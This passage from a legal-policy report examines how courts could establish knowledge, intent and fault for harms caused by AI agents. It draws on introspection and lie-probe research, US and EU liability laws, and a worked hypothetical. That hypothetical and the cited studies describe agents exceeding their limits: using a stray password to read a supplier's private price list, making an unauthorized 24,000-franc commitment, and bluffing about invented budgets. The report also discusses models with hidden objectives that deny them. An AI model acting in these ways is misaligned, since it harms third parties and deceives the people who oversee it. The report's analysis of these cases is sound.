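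He counts an answer as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

- it is accurate;
- it would have been different if the internal state had been different;
- the model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier words;
- the model first registered that it was in the state, and didn't just blurt out the word.

The last condition is the hardest to test, and his evidence for it is indirect. He asked models whether they detected an injected thought, so that they had to recognize something unusual before naming it.

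At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. The same injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain its correct reports. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

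A model's "yes" deserves much more weight than its "no". Suppose half of the trials contain an injection, as the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states. If the model reports one in five of the injections and denies noticing anything in all other trials, a denial lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50 to 44 percent.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intent. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it said it had meant to say the word. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier state before answering rather than just inventing an excuse. But Lindsey had written the word himself, so a model's claim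 that it meant to do something can be based on its internal state and still be wrong.

Lindsey also cites studies in which models showed some ability to identify tendencies they had learned in training, but this ability is patchy. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version that had learned to exploit the biases of a system that grades its answers. The original model had no hidden objective but answered that it had one. The altered version answered yes to having a "hidden objective", no to having a "secret objective", and then yes to having a secret objective to take over the world. It also answered no when asked whether it had been trained to exploit biases.

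Some models are less prone to false confessions. When Cooney's team asked about four traits that none of the models had been trained to show, 17.5 to 20 percent of Llama's answers were confessions, compared with at most 2.5 percent for two Qwen models.

The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can be more informative than the answer it writes. Before it writes "No", the model gives "Yes" some probability too. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities of admission and denial to detect lies by the eight models with hidden goals. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly better than the 0.908 of their most elaborate probe. An investigator with access to the model can measure these probabilities, while a cross-examiner has no equivalent for a human witness.

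### States that models act on but don't report

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) found a wide gap between what affects a model and what it reports. Ferrara used a direction that other researchers had found by comparing a model's activations for descriptions of pain with those for fear, sadness and similar states. He added it to the activations of three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The injection also altered what the models wrote, and they could have inferred the state from that text, so he asked the same question after showing them only the altered text.

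The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Without an extra round of training meant to stop it from denying feelings, it always reported that nothing had changed. Yet a probe using activations recorded just before the models answered could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent balanced accuracy across the models.

The state also affected what the model did. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain direction and in 16 to 29 percent with the sadness direction.

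Ferrara had removed the injection before asking the question, so the models might have had nothing left to report. He tested this by leaving the injection on while they answered. At about the strength the earlier researchers had used, the models still named pain in at most 1.9 percent of trials.

"Pain" may be a poor name for the state. In a check on one of the smaller models, the direction made the model call itself guilty or worthless, and none of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain. A wrong name could explain why a model doesn't say "pain", but not why the largest model said that nothing had changed.

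After training on 80 tasks, four of the model versions reported the injected state correctly every time on 40 new tasks, so the information was available for them to report. But when Ferrara trained two of the models on some states and tested them on others, they named the new states at most 6 percent of the time.

People also act on information they can't report, as George Harrison apparently did when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". In a condition called blindsight, some people with damage to the brain's visual areas say they see nothing in part of their field of vision but can point to objects there far more accurately than chance.

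The comparison helps show that information can guide behavior without being available for a report, but it is less helpful about awareness. People can normally report what they are aware of, so when a cooperative person says they saw nothing, that is good evidence that they weren't aware of seeing anything. A model's reports, however, depend on how developers trained it to talk about itself. When the researchers who found the pain direction trained a smaller model to stop denying feelings, it began reporting "a pattern with no emotional character" in over 90 percent of answers to one version of Ferrara's question, including when he had injected nothing. Its earlier denials and its later reports are therefore both weak evidence about awareness.

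Legal standards would differ in how they treat an internal state that changes a model's behavior but never appears in its self-reports. Copyright law ignores whether the copier was aware of copying, so the missing report wouldn't matter there. Actual knowledge, as the Supreme Court defined it in *Sulyma*, requires awareness, and such a state is weak evidence of that. It is better evidence under the approach of Gervais and Nay, who would ask how the system functioned.

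### What a positive reading means

Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. A flagged answer is 99 percent likely to be deceptive only if about half of all the answers are deceptive. A lawyer who overlooks this condition might give a jury the 99 percent figure based on the probe's error rates alone. The table shows the results for 100,000 answers.

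| Deceptive answers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

Which row applies depends on how the answer was found. If a company ran the probe on every conversation and sued over one that the probe flagged, the first row may apply. If investigators already had a false statement, a motive and a suspicious transcript, the chance of deception was already much higher before they used the probe. In every row, a positive reading multiplies the odds of deception by 95, and the starting odds depend on the other evidence.

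If a second, independent probe also flagged the answer, the 9 percent would rise to about 90 percent. But running the same probe again on the same activations gives the same result, and probes trained on similar data will probably make the same mistakes.

A probe's error rates can be much worse than its headline score suggests. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for false statements by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9 percent of the cases, and at 2 percent it caught 56.8 percent. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each turn has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest conversation of 20 turns has an 18 percent chance of at least one.

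A probe's false alarm rate also depends on which answers it is tested on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary chatbot answers, but in court the developer will say the disputed answer was an honest mistake or part of a role-play. A 1 percent false alarm rate on recipes and travel advice is almost no evidence of how often the probe flags honest mistakes.

### What a court would need

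In American federal courts, a party offering expert evidence must show that, more likely than not, it rests on enough facts and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges may also ask whether anyone has tested and reviewed the method, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field accept it. Lie detectors for people have a poor record in court. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting the lack of consensus that such evidence was reliable.

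For a probe, a judge should want at least the following:

- Activations from the model that made the statement, running on the full transcript. The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of one model while it processed transcripts from another, Google's Gemini. That may be a good way to spot false statements, but it can't show what Gemini knew.
- A threshold that the expert fixed before looking at the disputed answer, with error rates for whole answers of a similar kind. The correction from 96 to 73.2 percent shows how much can depend on this.
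- Evidence from outside the probe that the model had the information, such as correct answers to the same question when it had no reason to lie.
- An experiment in which changing the internal state changed the answer, and an equally disruptive random change did not.
- Access for the other side to the model, the probe and its training examples, so that its own expert can repeat the analysis. If the developer is the defendant, a court may have to order it to provide this.

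Training can also make probes unreliable, so both sides would need to know how the developer trained the model.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish the hope that lie detectors will help investigators decide where to look, alongside other evidence, from the stronger hope that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. In June 2026, they considered the stronger hope well out of reach. Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues in October bring it closer, but mostly on models that researchers had built for the purpose, where they already knew which answers were lies. For now, a probe reading is better suited to deciding which transcripts to investigate than to proving what a model knew.

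Even a reliable reading of a model's internal states would establish facts about the model, not about anyone at the company. But if staff had seen the reading before the harm, it would be relevant to what the company knew, as the flag on Van Rootselaar's account is.

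## Laws that set the mental element for AI harms

Legislators have recently differed widely on how much a company's knowledge of its own AI system should matter. Texas's AI statute requires intent for violations of its main prohibitions. A US Senate bill would require less than intent, and a House draft would impose liability without fault, as the European Union's new product liability rules do. California did not change the required mental states but barred defendants from blaming the AI.

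| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What someone must prove about the defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since January 1, 2026 | Intent, such as an intent to discriminate |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Whatever the underlying claim already requires |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, announced October 1, 2026 | Operators: recklessness. Developers: that they knew or should have known the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
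| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, released October 7, 2026 | No lack of care |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Member countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt it | No fault, but the product must have been defective |

### Intent in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a group protected by civil rights law. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent.

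Suppose a company's résumé-screening software accepts 30 percent of male applicants and 15 percent of female ones. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the Texas act, would need more than those figures to prove intent. An email asking for fewer women would probably be enough. The outcome is less clear if engineers notice the gap and the company keeps the software because it saves money. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts follow that test, knowing about the gap won't amount to intent, although refusing an easy fix would make the company's motives look suspicious.

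The Texas act protects constitutional rights even more narrowly. It bans only AI systems developed or deployed with the "sole intent" of infringing those rights, so a second purpose may be a complete defense. For example, a company that sold software for tracking protesters could point out that the software also finds stolen cars.

The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill cites testimony about AI systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". A rule that requires intent does not address inadvertent bias, though it gives companies certainty because nobody can break it by accident. But the employment law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* (2025) that intentional discrimination was already illegal. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* objected instead that the act gave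 the state government sweeping new responsibilities, including a new AI council.

A company in Texas risks little under this act by testing its software. The act protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The protection for testing would be more useful in a law against accidental discrimination, because a company that discriminates on purpose already knows it. Test results could still hurt the company under federal employment law, which lets applicants sue over some unintended discriminatory effects.

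### No defense of autonomy in California

In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* describes this as closing a liability shield, but defendants can still raise other defenses, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

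Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to cut heating costs. It turns off the heating in an empty apartment during a freeze, and a burst pipe floods the tenant below. The landlord can't use the defense that the agent acted on its own, but can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would ignore the minimum temperature. Unlike the first defense, this one depends on what a reasonable landlord would have expected, so the tenant can respond with earlier incidents or warnings in the manual. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, frequent hacking incidents could make it easier to argue that a new one was foreseeable.

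The tenant still has to prove negligence or some other existing claim, because AB 316 doesn't create a new one. It also doesn't attribute the agent's knowledge to the landlord. And because it covers only civil suits, it wouldn't help a prosecutor charge a company over its agent's hacking.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model product liability bill with a similar rule. It reasons that an AI model isn't a legal person, so responsibility rests with the companies behind it. Even so, AB 316 may not change much. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, cites a legal analysis concluding that existing law already settles who is responsible for an agent. Blaming the software was never a strong defense for someone who had chosen to use it, so AB 316's main effect may be to save claimants the cost of rebutting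 that defense.

A defendant whose test reveals a danger will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Not testing is also risky, because the tenant can argue that a reasonable company would have tested.

### Recklessness and "should know" in the Senate bill

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access to a computer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. After AI agents broke into several organizations' computers in 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy proposed amending the law.

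Their bill has separate rules for the operator who runs an agent and the developer who makes it. Two reports differ on whose recklessness counts in the operator's offense. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report from Taiwan, describes the offense as knowing that the agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes it as reckless deployment by the user. The first version would require a court to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk, which no existing test can reliably establish. The second is much more workable because prosecutors could use ordinary evidence, such as a warning the operator read before starting the agent, and the act already contains an offense of recklessly causing damage.

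Under the bill, according to 葉, a developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. Knowledge would be easy to prove against any leading developer, since these companies test their models' hacking skills and publish the scores. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists arguments a claimant might make about a badly designed agent: it lacked guardrails, it could take high-stakes actions without human approval, or nobody had tested it against foreseeable misuse. The same arguments would work under the bill.

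The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers. The rule for developers seems reasonable for compensation but harsh for a crime. Under the *Model Penal Code*, even criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. If the bill requires only ordinary carelessness, a manager could face prosecution for a mistake that would normally lead to damages. Murphy has said executives could go to prison if their products cause harm. Prison would be easier to justify if prosecutors had to prove that the executive personally knew of the risk.

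Hawley compares agents to other products and argues that whoever makes one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. He made this case in a subcommittee where the other Republicans mostly emphasized competition with China. The Trump administration also wants liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and how to divide responsibility between developers and users is also unsettled. Weil's warning is a strong objection to relying on existing law in hacking cases.

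A developer covered by the bill would gain from investigating its agent. Test results would be some of its best evidence that its safeguards were reasonable, and staying ignorant wouldn't help much because the bill includes the words "should have known". The developer's legal risk would come from releasing the agent after a report showed that the safeguards failed. An operator has less reason to investigate, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk. An operator who reads a warning and carries on might face liability that they might have escaped if they had never seen it.

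### Liability without fault

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, chose strict liability for her draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue. This would matter to a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the test that led to the attack on its servers. The law professor Paul Ohm, who considers the need to prove intent a limit of the hacking laws, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

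The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires no proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

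Suppose an AI agent that organizes a family's photographs deletes them all. The family has no way of knowing what went wrong inside the agent, but the directive makes the defect easier to prove:

1. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
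3. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the family shows that what it can't prove is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member countries may restrict this defense. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the developer knew, so failing to examine its own agent does not help a developer establish the defense.

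The directive covers injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Companies can't claim under it, and it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped with some of those claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output, if a connection was reasonably likely. Opponents of the proposal thought it overlapped too much with the product liability rules and the EU's AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, seeing "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on it, objected that this would leave legal uncertainty. Without the proposed directive, a business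 hacked by an AI agent has to rely on each country's ordinary fault rules.

Supporters of strict liability emphasize how hard fault is to prove. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill covers catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The Institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see" because the evidence is inside a few companies' labs, so the bill would not require them to prove either negligence or a defect. LawAI, a research institute, suggests strict liability for a narrower set of harms, such as those from biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. It notes that Congress has already imposed strict liability for releases of hazardous chemicals.

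Critics reply that companies would have to pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, and would release fewer useful products. Some also object to milder rules. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that an earlier Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy, although one of the bill's grounds for liability was a failure to take reasonable care. The argument about lost products is weaker against LawAI's version than against strict liability for every harm, because few useful products need to carry a risk of helping someone build a biological weapon.

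### How the standard affects testing

The standard matters before anyone is harmed, as a simple example shows. Suppose a developer's agent has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $10 million in damage. A test that always finds the flaw costs $100,000, and fixing the flaw costs $2 million. Testing, and fixing the flaw if there is one, costs $300,000 on average ($100,000 plus 10 percent of $2 million). Without the test, the expected damage is $1 million, so society is better off if the developer tests.

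The table assumes that the developer cares only about its own costs, and that a developer that tests for the flaw and fixes it has taken reasonable care.

| Standard | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | $0 | $100,000, since it needn't fix the flaw | Don't test |
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $300,000 | Don't test |
| Recklessness | $0 if staff have never noticed the risk, up to $1 million if they have | $300,000 | Depends on what staff already know |
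| Should have known | Up to $1 million, depending on the victim's chance of proving the case | $300,000 | Test, if that chance is above 30 percent |
| Strict liability | $1 million | $300,000 | Test |

An actual-knowledge rule has the worst effect, because a developer can become liable through what it learns from testing. The doctrine of willful blindness wouldn't fix this, since it requires a belief that a flaw is highly probable, and a developer who sees a 10 percent chance of one doesn't believe that. A protection for companies that test, like the one in Texas, would reduce the legal risk of testing, but testing still wouldn't be cheaper than doing nothing.

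Under a "should have known" standard, the victim's access to evidence matters a great deal. If the company holds all the relevant records and the victim has only a 20 percent chance of proving carelessness, skipping the test costs the developer $200,000 on average, and the developer saves money by not testing. Disclosure duties like the EU's can raise that chance above 30 percent without changing the standard. But a company that expects to hand over its test reports may write fewer of them. A presumption against companies that withhold evidence doesn't fully solve this, because it doesn't cover reports the company never wrote.

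Strict liability avoids the problem of proving carelessness, but it gives a developer enough reason to test only if the developer can pay for the harm. A startup with $2 million can't lose more than that, so skipping the test costs it $200,000 on average, less than the $300,000 for testing and fixing. This problem is worst for the catastrophic harms that the Future of Life Institute's second bill addresses, because they could bankrupt even a large developer. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that has to pay the full $10 million has a reason to require the test before selling the policy.

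## Proposed standards applied to one incident

Existing law is often unclear when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Scholars have proposed several standards, which are easier to compare when applied to the same facts.

### The towel order

A hotel group's purchasing manager tells an AI agent to find the lowest price for 20,000 bath towels. The hotel group rents the agent from a software developer and has given it access to the web, the purchasing department's email and an ordering system. One towel maker quotes $7.00 each. The agent finds a password that the towel maker's sales representative had accidentally forwarded in an old email. It uses the password to open the towel maker's private price list, which shows that a rival hotel group pays $6.10. The agent asks for the same price, gets it and places the order while the manager is in a meeting.

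The agent's log contains the line "This login probably isn't meant for us, but it is the fastest way to the lowest price." The hotel group saves $18,000. The towel maker notices the login a month later.

A human buyer who wrote that line would face serious legal trouble. But nobody can sue the agent, the manager didn't know about the password, and the developer had never heard of the towel maker.

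### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap." *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes his claim that the manufacturer or operator of a machine that learns "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour." If people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what such a machine does.

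How serious the gap is depends on how specifically one describes the event. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would use this password on this day, but anyone who gives an agent a mailbox and a price target could predict that it will sometimes find information it shouldn't use. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that such general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several people.

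Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, replies to the gap by tracing human choices through the making and use of an AI system. In the towel case there are five layers of them:

1. The developer chose what the agent's training would reward, such as completing tasks.
2. The developer chose the training examples and feedback, which may never have penalized the use of stray passwords.
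3. The hotel group connected the agent to its email and wrote its standing instructions.
4. The manager asked for the lowest price.
5. The hotel group decided how closely to check the agent's work and what to do about mistakes.

Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. A die's manufacturer doesn't choose any particular roll, but chooses the number of sides and the odds. Likewise, a developer doesn't choose an agent's exact steps, but influences how likely each one is, and can be reckless or negligent about the harmful ones. Hilbert concludes that the chain of human choices "is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated." It would break only if a system could replace its own goals with ones that didn't derive from human input at all, which no existing system can do.

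Hilbert's chain of human choices is a good answer to the claim that no human had anything to do with the harm. It is less successful at showing that anyone was at fault, because people can make all five kinds of choice carefully and still produce an agent that misuses a password. The chain also reaches back to investors, whom Hilbert includes in the first layer. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your chosen end. In this incident, though, the agent chose the means to the manager's end.

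The fifth layer could change the manager's position. If the manager reads the log the next day and uses the price list to negotiate another order, a human has knowingly used the towel maker's secret, and existing law can deal with that.

### Judging companies by their care

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two rules under which courts would mostly stop looking for a guilty mind. Where the law requires intent, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

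The towel maker would therefore need evidence of what a careful company would have done, such as blocking the use of passwords that the user hadn't supplied. It wouldn't have to prove what the agent or the manager knew. It could sue the hotel group over what the agent did on the group's behalf and how the group supervised the agent, and it could sue the developer over a careless design. Ayres and Balkin think a company shouldn't owe less care because it has replaced a person with software. If a human purchasing clerk had used the password to get a better price, the hotel group would probably have been liable.

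Their main justification is that subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the messages, partly because people unsure of the legal line might otherwise censor themselves. An AI program has no such fear, but the company that pays the damages does, and it may stop using agents for lawful work.

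A more basic worry is that objective standards erase the difference between an accident and a deliberate wrong. Suppose a second hotel group's manager had typed "use any login you can find." Both hotel groups may have failed to take reasonable care, but only the second meant to get into private systems. Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by keeping the ordinary rules for people who write prompts. In their example, someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with actual malice. The second manager's instruction would presumably also count as intent.

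Ayres and Balkin's approach ignores differences in the agent's behavior. If the companies had been equally careless, an agent that opens a price list the towel maker left public by mistake would create the same liability as one that notes that a login isn't meant for it and carries on. This is reasonable for compensation, since the hotel group is no more to blame in the second case. It would be unfair in a criminal trial, where a careless company could be presumed to have hacked intentionally. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal only to defamation and copyright. Copyright law suggests a compromise, because George Harrison owed money for copying he was unaware of but would have owed more for copying on purpose.

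### Treating the agent's act as intentional

Gervais and Nay focus more on how the agent behaved. They propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

| Factor | In the towel case |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong, because nobody suggested using a password |
| Persistence toward a goal | Strong, if the log shows that the agent first tried public prices and asked for a discount |
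| Encouraging people to rely on it | Weak, because the towel maker didn't trust the agent with anything |
| Opacity | Weak, because the log explains the step |
| Risky setting, such as healthcare or work with children | Weak |

The proposal doesn't set how many factors are enough to establish intent, and it allows the same act to count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. A court could decide the towel case either way. The last three factors support holding someone liable more than they show intent. Because opacity counts as a factor, the case for intent would be stronger if the log were missing. That makes sense as a penalty for poor records, but not as a conclusion about what the agent was trying to do.

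Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. In their fifty programming trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of obstacle occurred together, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with a different method, such as another programming language.

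The second experiment is closer to the towel order. Two AI agents negotiated a software license 100 times, one told to minimize cost and the other to maximize revenue. They reached agreement every time, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. They also invented budget limits and costs, although nobody had told them to bluff.

These results show that agents find their own ways to reach a goal. They are weaker evidence of intention, since a thermostat also keeps to one goal. Gervais and Nay also argue that such evidence makes it harder for companies to deny knowing what agents may do. But bluffing about a budget is common among human negotiators and very different from using someone else's password. A published experiment also shows only what the hotel group could have learned, which isn't enough to establish recklessness.

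If a court treated the access as intentional, the hotel group would be the obvious defendant, because agency law generally makes those who delegate broad discretion bear the risk of how the agent uses it. The developer could share liability because of its design choices.

Critics may worry that saying "the agent intended it" lets companies blame the machine. Gervais and Nay reply that companies are more likely to escape liability when courts treat the agent's behavior as legally meaningless, because each human can then point to the agent's autonomy. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a federal appeals court treated a recommendation algorithm's choices as TikTok's own conduct. Their reply works as long as courts always attribute the agent's intent to someone. But an employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does on private business, and a company could argue that an agent with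 its own intentions was likewise acting for itself. California's AB 316 rules out autonomy as a defense in civil cases, but most places have no such law.

### Design records as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang avoid that argument by never asking a court to find that the agent intended anything. They use three features of the AI system as evidence about the people responsible for it:

- its goals, as evidence of what those people intended;
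- its predictions, as evidence of what they could have foreseen;
- its safeguards, as evidence of how much care they took.

A court would then draw a diagram with arrows showing how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another, and mark each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to how much that influence contributed to the harm. Suppose the developer had written in its documents that completing a purchase ranked above staying within the law, and its test reports showed earlier versions of the agent using passwords they came across. The arrow from the developer to the agent would be heavy. The arrow from the manager would be light, unless the manager had typed "use any login you can find," in which case it would be heavy.

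A goal such as "find the lowest price" proves very little by itself, because every purchasing department has it. A goal that explicitly included getting around access controls would be direct evidence of intent. For safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang rely on a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter that blocks stray passwords would cost $200,000 a year, and each customer's agent has a 10 percent chance each year of causing an $18,000 loss. For the hotel group alone, P × L is $1,800, so it wasn't careless not to build the filter. A developer with 1,000 such customers faces an expected loss of $1.8 million, so it was careless to leave the filter out.

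The warning in the towel agent's log doesn't show what the developer or the hotel group could foresee, because the agent wrote it moments before opening the price list, when nobody was reading the log. Mukherjee and Chang have a similar example, in which an agent logs a warning about copyright and continues, but they treat that warning as something the developer should have acted on. The towel agent's warning does show that the agent could recognize the problem, which suggests the developer could have made it stop and ask. Similar warnings from earlier jobs would be much better evidence of foresight, especially if someone had read them.

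Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should be treated as knowing about risks described in their training data, though they leave the limits of this idea to the courts. The limits would have to be narrow, because training data taken from much of the internet describes nearly every known risk, and a broad rule would treat developers as knowing about nearly all of those risks.

The developer holds much of this evidence. Mukherjee and Chang answer that courts can order companies to hand over design documents and logs, protect trade secrets and appoint neutral experts. These powers help only a victim who has already discovered enough to sue. The towel maker might never have noticed the login, which looked ordinary and used a valid password. The records are also split between the hotel group, which has the manager's instruction, and the developer, which has the test reports.

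Hilbert would shift the burden of proof. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume a defect unless the company showed that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant that can't explain its own system. Either rule would help the towel maker once it knew whom to sue.

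### Requiring the agent to ask

Yao proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard, which judges a developer by whether its agent has four features:

1. It describes any high-risk action and gets approval before taking it.
2. It shows how certain it is and where its information came from.
3. It checks during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wants.
4. It keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

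The first feature would probably have prevented the incident, because using another company's login affects a third party and may be illegal.

To decide who is liable, Yao would have a court ask four questions about the harmful step. The first is whether a human had set an overall goal, and here a human had set the goal of finding the lowest price. The second is whether a chain of recorded steps connects that goal to the harmful step. It does, because the agent opened the list to learn how low the price could go. The third is whether the step stayed within the agent's permissions, and it did not if they covered only the hotel group's own accounts. The fourth is whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without approval, and it did.

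In Yao's real example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, an unauthorized means to an authorized goal. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao compares such agents to independent contractors. Someone who hires a contractor to produce a result and lets the contractor choose the methods generally isn't liable for those methods. The agent can't be liable, so Yao would place liability on whoever built or deployed it without adequate limits. If the agent had instead sold the price list to a stranger, the sale would have had no connection to buying towels. Yao would treat that agent like an employee who had abandoned the job, and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

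Under the standards proposed by Ayres and Balkin and by Gervais and Nay, responsibility falls at least as much on the hotel group as on the developer, while under Yao's it falls more on the developer. The contractor comparison is doubtful because a human contractor can usually be sued and may have insurance, whereas the agent has neither money nor legal status. The hotel group also kept the $18,000. It would be simpler to let the towel maker sue the hotel group, which could then seek repayment from the developer if the missing approval step was to blame.

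An approval step can also turn the agent's information into a person's knowledge. If the screen shows "This password seems to belong to the towel maker's staff. Use it?" and the manager clicks yes, a human has knowingly authorized the access. A screen that shows only "Continue with saved login?" gives the manager much less information. Yao concedes that users may get used to approving everything. If the hotel group had knowingly switched off approvals, its share of the fault could rise, but Yao wouldn't accept a single setting as permission for every legally risky act.

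The developer still controls the records. Yao would treat missing or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design. A complete log could also mislead, because a developer might train its agent not to write sentences like "This login probably isn't meant for us." Yao's four questions could mostly still be answered, since they depend on what the agent did and what it had permission to do.

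### Giving the agent legal duties

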